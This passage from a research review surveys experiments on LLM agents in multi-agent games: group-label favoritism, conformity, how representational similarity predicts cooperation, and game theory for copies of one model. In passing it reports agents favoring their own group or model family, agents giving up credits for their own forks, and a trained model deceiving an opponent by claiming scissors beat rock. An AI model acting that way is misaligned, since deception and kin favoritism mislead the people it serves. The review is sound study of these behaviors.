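The rise to 16.4 percent for a same-family majority was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. Soffer and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed 40.8 percent of the time without labels and less often with any label. Without that model, the same-family effect is 4.4 points and clearly significant. But an effect found by dropping a model after seeing its results is weaker evidence than one from a planned test.

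The discount for other families is much clearer, cutting conformity roughly in half. The other family was always GPT, so the models may have been responding to GPT in particular. That can't be the whole explanation, because the meaningless split into blue and green produced an even larger discount. Human majorities, however, produced no significant discount. The researchers suggest that training teaches models to defer to people, or that models already treat unlabeled participants as human.

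Because the majority was always wrong, ignoring it made the models more accurate, but ignoring the other family would make them less accurate when that family is right. Soffer and colleagues also found that a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to side with its own group's mistake. Averaged over the three kinds of groups, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7 percent to 21.4 percent when one participant from the other group gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments with people, which had no group labels, a correct ally sharply reduced conformity.

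Asking models to reason step by step removed most of these effects. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7 percent. With labels, it averaged 8.1 percent for the model's own group and 5.6 percent for the other, and neither differed significantly from the rate without labels. Small effects remained only for blue and green. By contrast, describing the other participants as safety-aligned changed how much models conformed overall but left both group effects in place.

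The agents in the voting games also reasoned, often at great length, but still formed factions. This may be because the question of who should lead has no correct answer that a model can work out, unlike a logic problem. Even on the science questions, labels may have had more effect on whom agents supported than on what they answered.

Descriptions of imaginary people can have a similar effect. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas and showed each agent two different wrong answers, one from an agent with a similar persona and one from an agent with a dissimilar one. The agents accepted the similar agent's answer more often, and the preference grew as the difference between the two personas widened. Hiding the personas nearly eliminated the preference, and telling agents to judge arguments only on their merits reduced it.

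### When favoritism costs something

An agent loses no points by voting for a leader who shares its label. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether labels still matter when an agent must give up its own points to favor its group. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent then made a series of one-time choices.

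All eight agents ran on the same model, so any favoritism between the two groups can't be due to kinship. Chen ran the full experiment on 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

When the agent had to give away all ten points, the label alone produced strong favoritism in 12 of the OpenAI models before any play. Agents typically gave their own group about 6 points more. When the agent could keep points for itself, this gap fell to about 2 points. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 9.6 points to 2.3.

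This drop is partly arithmetic, because an agent that keeps 7 points has only 3 left to give, and agents with no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 on average. But the wording of the task in which agents received nothing themselves also seems to have encouraged one-sided choices. In one set of tests, more than half of the agents' choices gave everything to one side. When Chen deleted only the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, that share fell to 25 percent.

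The costly choices depended much more on what the agents had seen. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds of play added about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism. The effect also extended to strangers who had the group's label but had never played. To find out what the agents were learning, Chen replaced the real records of play with invented ones:

- When the record showed each group favoring itself, agents favored their own group.
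- When it showed everyone dividing points evenly, favoritism was between 0 and 1.6 points.
- When it showed the agent's own group favoring the other group, all 15 OpenAI models favored the other group too, by between 0.8 and 9 points.

Chen concludes that agents conform to the behavior they have observed and use the label to decide which strangers to apply it to. Knowledge about an individual can override this. When a member of an agent's own group had been stingy towards it and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest still favored their group.

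Two further tests support this account. Hiding the labels alone didn't remove favoritism, because agents remembered which group each individual belonged to, but hiding the labels and renaming the individuals almost eliminated it. After switching groups, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favored strangers with their new group's label over strangers with their old group's label, so their favoritism doesn't seem to stay tied to their original group.

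Models differed in how readily they favored their own group. GPT-6 Astra divided points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the history came from real play, but favored its own group by 5.6 points after reading an invented history of favoritism. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 favored its own group by only 0.8 points in the same test, although it did copy generosity towards the other group. A population of fair agents might therefore stay fair until they see others favoring their own group.

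These results are sensitive to wording. A plainer version of the prompt removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen also makes the strongest claim about history only for nine of the more capable OpenAI models. The experiment didn't use model families as labels, but the color experiments suggest that this makes little difference, since arbitrary labels divided agents about as well as family names did.

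The factions in the voting games may have had both causes. Agents lost nothing by supporting a leader with the same label, so the label alone could have had a large effect. They could also see some others voting along group lines and copy them. A version in which agents gave up points to support their own side would help show how much of the effect comes from the label alone.

### Models that encode text alike

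The best evidence for kinship comes from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, which compares how pairs of models encode the same texts with how well they play together. The researchers used 23 open models from eight families and tested all 276 pairs, including 23 in which a model played with itself. They measured similarity before any games took place:

1. They gave both models the same 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and recorded the internal activity of every layer at the end of each passage.
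2. They used a method called centered kernel alignment to compare a layer of one model with a layer of the other. The score is close to 1 if the two layers treat the same passages as alike, and close to 0 if they don't.
3. They averaged the scores over every combination of layers.

This average includes comparisons between early and late layers, so even a model paired with itself can score below 1. Scores ranged from 0.106, for two sizes of Gemma 3, to 0.92, for Phi-4 with itself. Models from the same family usually encode text more alike than other pairs do, but the Gemma pair is an exception.

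The models played four games that the researchers classed as cooperative. The last column below applies the paper's estimates to the least and most similar pairs:

| Game | Rules | Predicted result, least to most similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Word guessing** | One player gives a one-word hint for a secret word, and the other guesses it from the hint and the first letter | 9 to 15 correct out of 26 |
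| **Public goods** | Over five rounds, players put money into a pot that grows by 30 percent and is split evenly | $154 to $197 each, from a start of $100 |
| **Divide a dollar** | Over five rounds, each player demands a share of $1, and both get nothing if the demands exceed $1 | $1.52 to $1.87 each |
| **Number guessing** | Over five rounds, each player tries to name two-thirds of the average of both numbers | 421 to 436 points out of 500 |

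The estimates account for some models doing better than others with any partner. The results were similar when the researchers measured similarity with math problems or general questions instead of Wikipedia passages.

The association remained after adjusting for differences in the models' general ability. Another analysis controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, or split text into tokens in the same way, and for how much they differed in size. Similarity still had the largest effect, so the result does not arise only because copies do well together. Being identical and sharing a family also had significant effects of their own.

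Similarity also had a drawback in four writing tasks, including stories and haiku. Two models brainstormed separately, then each wrote a piece after seeing both sets of ideas. Over ten attempts, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct pieces, especially in the haiku task, with no clear difference in quality. Their pieces were also closer to what each model wrote from its own ideas alone. This fits the earlier evidence that copies do poorly when a task rewards difference.

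Similarity in the first third of the layers had the strongest association with the results. According to *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, this suggests that similar models encode word meanings in similar ways. But the study compared existing models without changing how similar they were, so something the researchers couldn't measure, such as overlap in training data, may explain both the similarity and the better play.

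### Goodwill or mutual prediction

The prompts described the partner only as "another one" or "the other player", without naming the model. In three of the games, each player saw the other's reasoning after every round, which could reveal its identity. In one published example, GPT-OSS-20B wrote in its reasoning that it had to respond as ChatGPT. But the largest effect was in word guessing, where the guesser saw only a letter and a one-word hint. Similar models can therefore do better together without recognizing each other.

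Goodwill matters little in that game, because both players want the guess to be right. GPT-OSS-20B chose the word "mystery" and gave the hint "puzzle", and a copy of it guessed correctly. When Falcon3-10B gave "night" as a hint for "moon", GPT-OSS-20B guessed "midnight". The copies had the same associations. Hofstadter likewise used associations to explain why people read his letter differently.

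Number guessing also mostly rewards prediction, because a player does best by naming half of whatever number the other chooses. Once the researchers controlled for the gap between the players' choices, similarity no longer had a significant effect. In divide a dollar, the players disagree about who should get more, but both gain if they have compatible expectations about a fair split.

The public goods game is the best test of willingness to cooperate. Each dollar a player contributes returns only 65 cents to that player but gives the pair a net gain of 30 cents. A pair can earn more only by contributing more, so the similar pairs must have been more cooperative. Similarity still predicted earnings after the researchers controlled for the difference between the two players' contributions.

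But even this may not be goodwill, because over five rounds a player could contribute to encourage its partner to do the same. The players also read each other's explanations, and similar models may have found those easier to follow or more convincing. The most similar pairs were still far from full cooperation, since contributing everything in every round would have left each player with $371 instead of $197. A better test of goodwill, which none of these studies includes, would be a single choice to give up points for another agent, with no labels and no chance of repayment.

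### Why both findings can be true

Similar models play better together, yet the unlabeled agents in the voting games did not group themselves by family. Both findings can hold because the studies measured different things. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* measures how well two models do once someone has paired them, while Del Giudice and colleagues measured whom agents follow when they can choose among many. An agent could understand models from its own family a little better without supporting them more, which is consistent with the small difference in how well models predicted each other's messages.

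Unlabeled agents showed a slight preference for their own family in Leader Election with 12 agents split evenly between families. The ratio of same-family to different-family agreement was 1.16, too low to count as a faction. It fell to 0.99 when the researchers gave all the models the same randomness settings, so the preference may have come from differences in those settings rather than from the models themselves.

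The voting games can't show whether related models would have coordinated faster, because every group contained several families. But unlabeled mixed groups elected a leader in at least 99 percent of games, so a group can coordinate without kinship. Family is only a rough guide to how similarly two models encode text, and an experiment that grouped agents by measured similarity instead might find clusters that these games missed.

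Labels currently explain favoritism better than kinship does, though kinship may help models understand each other. The evidence for labels is stronger because researchers changed the labels directly and the agents' behavior changed with them. No experiment covered here shows an agent giving up its own payoff for an unlabeled relative. The models that Perrault and Wilder tested sometimes gave up credits for their own continuations and forks, but the prompts had told them which agents those were.

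A platform that wants to help similar agents cooperate could tell them which model family the others belong to. This would give them some information about similarity, but it could also divide them into factions. A record of the other agent's past behavior might work better. In Chen's experiments, the stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group when the two conflicted.

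## What correlation changes in predictions about dilemmas

Predictions about social dilemmas are usually based on what one agent gains by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs the same. When agents share a model, a change in one may come with a change in others. How much this alters a prediction depends on the game and on who makes the change. A user who rewrites one agent's prompt can reach the opposite conclusion from a developer who retrains the model all the agents share, even if the payoffs are the same.

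### Public goods games

In a public goods game with *n* players and a pool multiplied by *a*, each contributed point returns *a*/*n* points to every player. If *a* is less than *n*, independent players should contribute nothing.

Now suppose an agent thinks that if it switches from keeping its point to contributing, each other player will make the same switch with probability *b*. It then expects (*n* − 1) × *b* contributions on top of its own, and switching pays if

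(*a*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*b*) > 1,

or equivalently if *b* > (*n*/*a* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their similarity equilibrium. With a multiplier of 1.5, it is 0.5 for three players and 0.63 for ten, and it approaches 0.67 as the group grows.

Larger groups therefore need more similarity, but not much more, because each extra player reduces everyone's share of the pool but may also contribute to it. If each contributed point instead returned half a point to every player regardless of group size, the required similarity would fall from 0.5 for three players to 0.11 for ten. Real public goods can be of either kind. A fund is split into smaller shares as the group grows, while a bug fix in shared software can help every member equally.

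Full contribution can be stable even when an agent is more similar to some players than to others. Kundu and colleagues show that it is stable if each player's similarities to the others add up to at least *n*/*a* − 1. With ten players and a multiplier of 1.5, the sum must be at least 5.67, so an agent with six exact copies among the other nine players has reason to contribute, but the three strangers don't. If the seven copies contribute and the strangers keep their points, each copy ends up with 1.05 points, barely more than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed. Each stranger gets 2.05, so most of the gain from the copies' contributions goes to the strangers.

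These thresholds apply to an agent that accepts the evidential argument and calculates correctly. In three-player tests, most models contributed less than they should have under the formula.

### Chicken between copies

In Kundu and colleagues' version of Chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each.

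If the drivers decide independently and use the same strategy, they are in equilibrium when each goes straight 10 percent of the time. Going straight is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1. Swerving is also worth −0.1, so neither driver gains by changing. They crash in 1 percent of games.

The calculation is different if two copies must use the same policy. If each goes straight with probability *q*, the gains and losses when only one goes straight cancel out on average, so only the crashes matter. The expected payoff is −10*q*², so the best policy is to always swerve, which gives a payoff of 0.

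As similarity increases, the prediction in the Prisoner's Dilemma jumps from defection to cooperation at one level of similarity, while the prediction in Chicken changes gradually. Kundu and colleagues calculate that drivers with similarity *b* go straight with probability (1 − *b*)/(10(1 + *b*)). That probability is 10 percent when *b* is 0, about 3.3 percent when *b* is 0.5, and about 0.5 percent when *b* is 0.9.

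Always swerving is stable only between exact copies. Suppose both drivers always swerve, and one considers switching to a policy of going straight with a small probability *e*. If the other would adopt the same policy with probability *b*, the first driver expects to gain *e*(1 − *b*) from going straight alone more often than the other does, and to lose 10*b* × *e*² from crashes. When *e* is small, *e*² is much smaller, so the driver can gain overall by choosing a small enough *e* whenever *b* is below 1.

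A shared policy can also lead to a bad outcome for both agents. In the game of Chicken, two copies of Gemma 4 that were falsely told they were 0 percent similar would both go straight and crash every time.

These payoffs are unusually favorable to copies, because the drivers' total payoff is 0 whenever they avoid a crash. If going straight alone had a payoff of 3, the pair would do better with one driver going straight and the other swerving. Copies with the same prompt would then have the same trouble as in other games that reward players for choosing different actions.

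*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tested 13 models in Chicken and other games after telling them that the other player was running the same model. A score of 0 means the joint payoff at the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 means the best possible joint payoff. In Chicken, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored well above 0, but most of the 11 smaller open models scored close to 0, about what independent players would get. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. The paper compared the models with a calculated equilibrium, not with the same models facing strangers, so some of this cooperation may not have come from knowing that the other player was a copy.

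The open models did worse in games between two teams of two or three agents. When each agent had three actions, most models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of cost.

### How common a model has to be

An agent often won't know whether it is facing a copy. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the agents it meets run the same model and that it can't tell which ones they are. The developer has to choose one policy for every copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. If agents on other models cooperate with probability *q*, the copies' average payoffs are:

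- Always cooperating: 2*f* + 2*q*(1 − *f*)
- Always defecting: *f* + (1 + 2*q*)(1 − *f*)

The difference is 2*f* − 1, whatever the other models do, so always cooperating is better only if *f* exceeds one half. If a model with a third of the market cooperated with everyone, its users would score a third of a point less per game. If mutual cooperation were worth 5 points and defecting alone 6, always cooperating would be better for any share above one fifth.

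The threshold disappears if copies can recognize each other reliably. Cooperating with copies and defecting against everyone else earns 1 point more than always defecting in each meeting between copies and the same in other meetings, so it does better at any market share.

Evolutionary biologists use a similar condition, Hamilton's rule, to explain why animals help each other. Helping spreads if *r* × *B* > *C*, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their relatedness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so *r* must exceed one half.

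Relatedness originally meant shared ancestry, but *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the general form of the rule also covers correlations that have other causes. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* defines *r* as the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector meets one. This has the same form as *c* − *d*, which determines whether evidential decision theory recommends cooperating.

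A large market share doesn't create assortment, biologists' term for the tendency of similar individuals to meet each other. Suppose 60 percent of agents cooperate and all agents meet at random. Cooperators meet a cooperator 60 percent of the time, but so do defectors, so *r* is 0 and the defectors score 1 point more. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) points out that standard evolutionary models assume random matching, which is why cooperation never emerges in their Prisoner's Dilemmas. It distinguishes random matching from the case where a population effectively plays itself.

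The developer's decision is closer to that second case. A copy of the model meets another copy with probability *f*, and in those games both cooperate or both defect, depending on which the developer chooses. The developer is comparing two possible populations, with *f* in place of *r*.

The simple form of Hamilton's rule works here because cooperating always costs 1 point and gives 2. In Chicken, the effect of going straight depends on what the other driver does, so a single cost and benefit can't describe it. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, derives a set of rules that covers many more ways one individual's success can depend on others' behavior.

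### Whose choice it is

Suppose a model has a 60 percent share, all its copies cooperate, and all other agents defect. The copies average 1.2 points and the others average 2.2. Whether the copies should defect depends on who is choosing:

- **A user** who tells one agent to defect raises its average from 1.2 to 2.2, because the other copies still cooperate.
- **A developer** who makes every copy defect lowers their average from 1.2 to 1.
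- **An agent** choosing for itself will reason like the user if it follows causal decision theory. If it follows evidential decision theory, it should cooperate when its model's share multiplied by the chance that a copy follows its choice exceeds one half. With a 60 percent share, that chance must be above 83 percent.

Even where cooperating with everyone is the developer's best policy, it may not last, because users of rival models do better than the developer's own users. If users switch to those rivals, the model's share will shrink, and once it drops below one half, cooperating with everyone is no longer the developer's best policy.

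Training can play the same role as the user or the developer, depending on what it rewards. In the LessWrong experiment, Kimi learned to defect against its own copies because training compared each reply with others to the same prompt. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in longer games. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each against its own latest version, and rewarded each player for its own payoff. All the models became greedy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two bargaining games.

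In Trust-and-Split, one of the bargaining games, two players divide a set of coins. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. After training, agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

When Piche and colleagues rewarded each player with the sum of both payoffs, the agents learned to leave the coins to whoever valued them more. They averaged 49.9 points a round with each other, compared with 27.5 for the greedy agents. This reward gives the other player's benefit full weight, like setting *r* to 1 in Hamilton's rule. Training copies together doesn't have that effect if each player's reward excludes the other's payoff.

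### Strategies that compete in populations

Changes by individual users can add up to a change in the whole population. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, simulated this with strategies that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Players scored 3 points a round when both cooperated, 1 when both defected, and 5 for defecting alone. The researchers asked the models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, collected 25 of each for every model and style of prompt, and had GPT-4o turn them into computer programs.

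They then set up groups of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, each player drew a random strategy from the 25 with its attitude. After everyone had played everyone else, one randomly chosen player copied another's attitude, with high scorers more likely to be copied. This continued until only one attitude was left. The table shows how often that was the aggressive one. In the games with noise, each action had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

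| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 start aggressive | Same, with noise | 8 of 12 start aggressive | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, plain prompt** | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| **GPT-4o, with self-critique** | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| **GPT-4o, real-world scenario** | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| **Claude, plain prompt** | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| **Claude, with self-critique** | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
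| **If attitude made no difference** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggressive strategies usually took over less often than they would have by chance. Cooperative and neutral strategies mostly began by cooperating and then copied the other player's last move, so they did well with each other and limited their losses against aggressive ones. Noise helped aggressive strategies in all but one comparison. Willis and colleagues suggest that players find it harder to recognize exploitation when a defection might be a mistake.

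The starting mix mattered because cooperation is an advantage only if enough others return it. With GPT-4o's plain prompt and eight aggressive players, the published average payoffs imply that all three attitudes earn about 1.94 points a round, which explains why aggression won about as often as expected by chance. With fewer aggressive players, the other two attitudes earn more than aggression does. In a single-round game, however, defectors earn more than cooperators whatever the mix.

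All three attitudes came from the same model, so the share of agents running a model can differ greatly from the share following one policy. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, measured how much the prompted attitude changed behavior in three newer models. In a public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated in 68 percent of the test situations when the model was prompted for something like "altruistic" or "collective" behavior, and in 8 percent when it was prompted for something like "selfish" behavior.

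The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The public goods game lasted 20 rounds and had a multiplier of 2. When agents played in groups of four, 40 percent of users ended up with collective strategies, and total payoffs were 65 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, those figures fell to 11 percent and 4 percent. Groups of 64 also did poorly in a game about preventing a disaster and in one about sharing a resource that regrows.

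Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some, by chance, consisted entirely of collective strategies and earned enough for others to copy them. Each player's greater influence in a small group probably helped too. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the larger group, one player also has little effect on the number of contributors, which everyone else responds to.

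Group size would have much less effect on the similarity needed for cooperation. In the same game, the threshold for *b* is 0.33 with four players, 0.49 with 64 and 0.50 with 256. Independent users may therefore stop cooperating as groups grow, but agents with a similarity of 0.6 would still have reason to contribute in a group of any size.

### What self-play can show

Many experiments on copies repeat a game under a single prompt. A thousand one-round games between two copies give 2,000 choices. If the copies cooperate about 90 percent of the time, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. But the researcher has measured only one policy precisely and knows little about what the model does with other prompts.

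Suppose cooperation rates vary between users' prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If a researcher runs 1,000 games with one randomly chosen prompt, the result could easily be 30 points away from the average across users, and running more games with that prompt would not remove this error. Spreading the 1,000 games over 25 random prompts would reduce the typical error to about 6 points.

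Researchers also need several prompts to measure correlation, because two copies choose independently when the prompt is fixed. A better test would change the prompt for both copies and check whether their choices shift together, then give each copy a different prompt, as real users would.

Self-play also can't distinguish an agent that cooperates with everyone from one that cooperates only with copies of itself. Cross-play can, and it sometimes reverses the ranking of agents. Piche and colleagues compared their agents trained on summed payoffs with agents trained by Advantage Alignment, which reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done well and discourages those actions when the agent has done badly.

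| Agent in Trust-and-Split | Points with itself | Points against greedy agents | Greedy agents' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on summed payoffs** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on summed payoffs would look best if judged only by self-play, but greedy agents exploit them badly. Advantage Alignment still isn't fully reliable, since two of its eight training runs produced greedy agents.

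### When one update changes many agents

Separate learners usually adapt a little at a time, which gives the others a chance to respond. In the 12-player simulations, only one player changed its attitude at each step. But a developer that updates a shared model can change a large part of a population at once.

In those simulations, with GPT-4o's plain prompt, aggression took over in 66 percent of runs that began with eight aggressive players and in 14 percent of runs that began with four. If four of the eight aggressive players ran on one model, a single update that made them cooperative or neutral would move the group roughly from the first starting point to the second, which could make a takeover much less likely. An update that made four players aggressive could have the opposite effect.

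When many agents share a model, a sudden change in their behavior could move a population out of a poor outcome where separate learners would stay stuck. In Stag Hunt, if everyone hunts hare, no hunter gains by switching to stag alone. But if one model runs more than 60 percent of the hunters and they meet at random, all its copies gain by switching together.

Testing an update on a few agents can give the wrong answer about how it will perform once every copy has it. Take the model with a 60 percent share whose copies cooperate while everyone else defects. Its developer tries a defecting version on 1 percent of the copies. The test agents average about 2.2 points and the other copies about 1.2, so the new version looks much better. Once every copy has the update, they all average 1 point. The test missed this drop because 99 percent of the copies were still cooperating.

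Releasing updates gradually, as Hammond and colleagues advise, would help only if the developer also tracked the average payoff of all its agents, because at every stage of the release, updated agents would earn 1 point more than agents not yet updated, even as the average payoff for both groups fell.

When agents share a model, one exploit can also work against many of them. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B with reasoning effort set to low. The Qwen model learned to exploit its opponent in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. The same exploit would probably work on any copy of GPT-OSS-120B with the same settings, but separately trained opponents might not share the weakness.

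These are calculations and simulations. None of the studies followed a population of deployed agents through a model update.

### Which gridworld predictions survive

In Leibo and colleagues' gridworld experiments, how often agents fired in Gathering depended on how scarce apples had been during training. Later papers sometimes simplify this result. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), for example, credits them with showing that independent learners converge to defection.

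That link between scarcity and aggression should hold if developers train copies on their individual payoffs. Kimi and the models that Piche and colleagues trained became greedy even though they were playing copies of themselves. The link might not hold if training rewarded the copies' total payoff, because they gain nothing as a group by knocking each other out of play. The effects of ability should also hold, since an agent has to be able to aim a beam or coordinate a hunt whether or not it shares a model with the others.

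The prediction that agents will settle on an outcome where nobody gains by changing alone must specify who can change what. It still applies when each user controls one agent, but a developer who controls every copy may prefer an outcome that any single user would want to abandon.

In the game of Chicken, two agents that learn separately can settle into different roles, with one going straight and the other swerving. Copies of the same model can do this reliably only if their prompts, positions or histories differ.

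Some proposed remedies also depend on how the other player learns. LOLA, for example, has an agent anticipate its opponent's next learning step and steer that step towards cooperation. A deployed language model usually keeps the same weights throughout a game, so an opponent can influence it only through what it reads. Its weights change when the developer retrains it, which may be months later and affects every copy.

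Two copies of an agent in a gridworld rarely see the same thing at the same time. One may be next to an apple while the other is out of play, so they can share a policy and still take different actions at almost every step. Comparing their actions step by step would make them look less alike than they are. A better measure would compare how they respond to the same situation, such as being hit by a rival.
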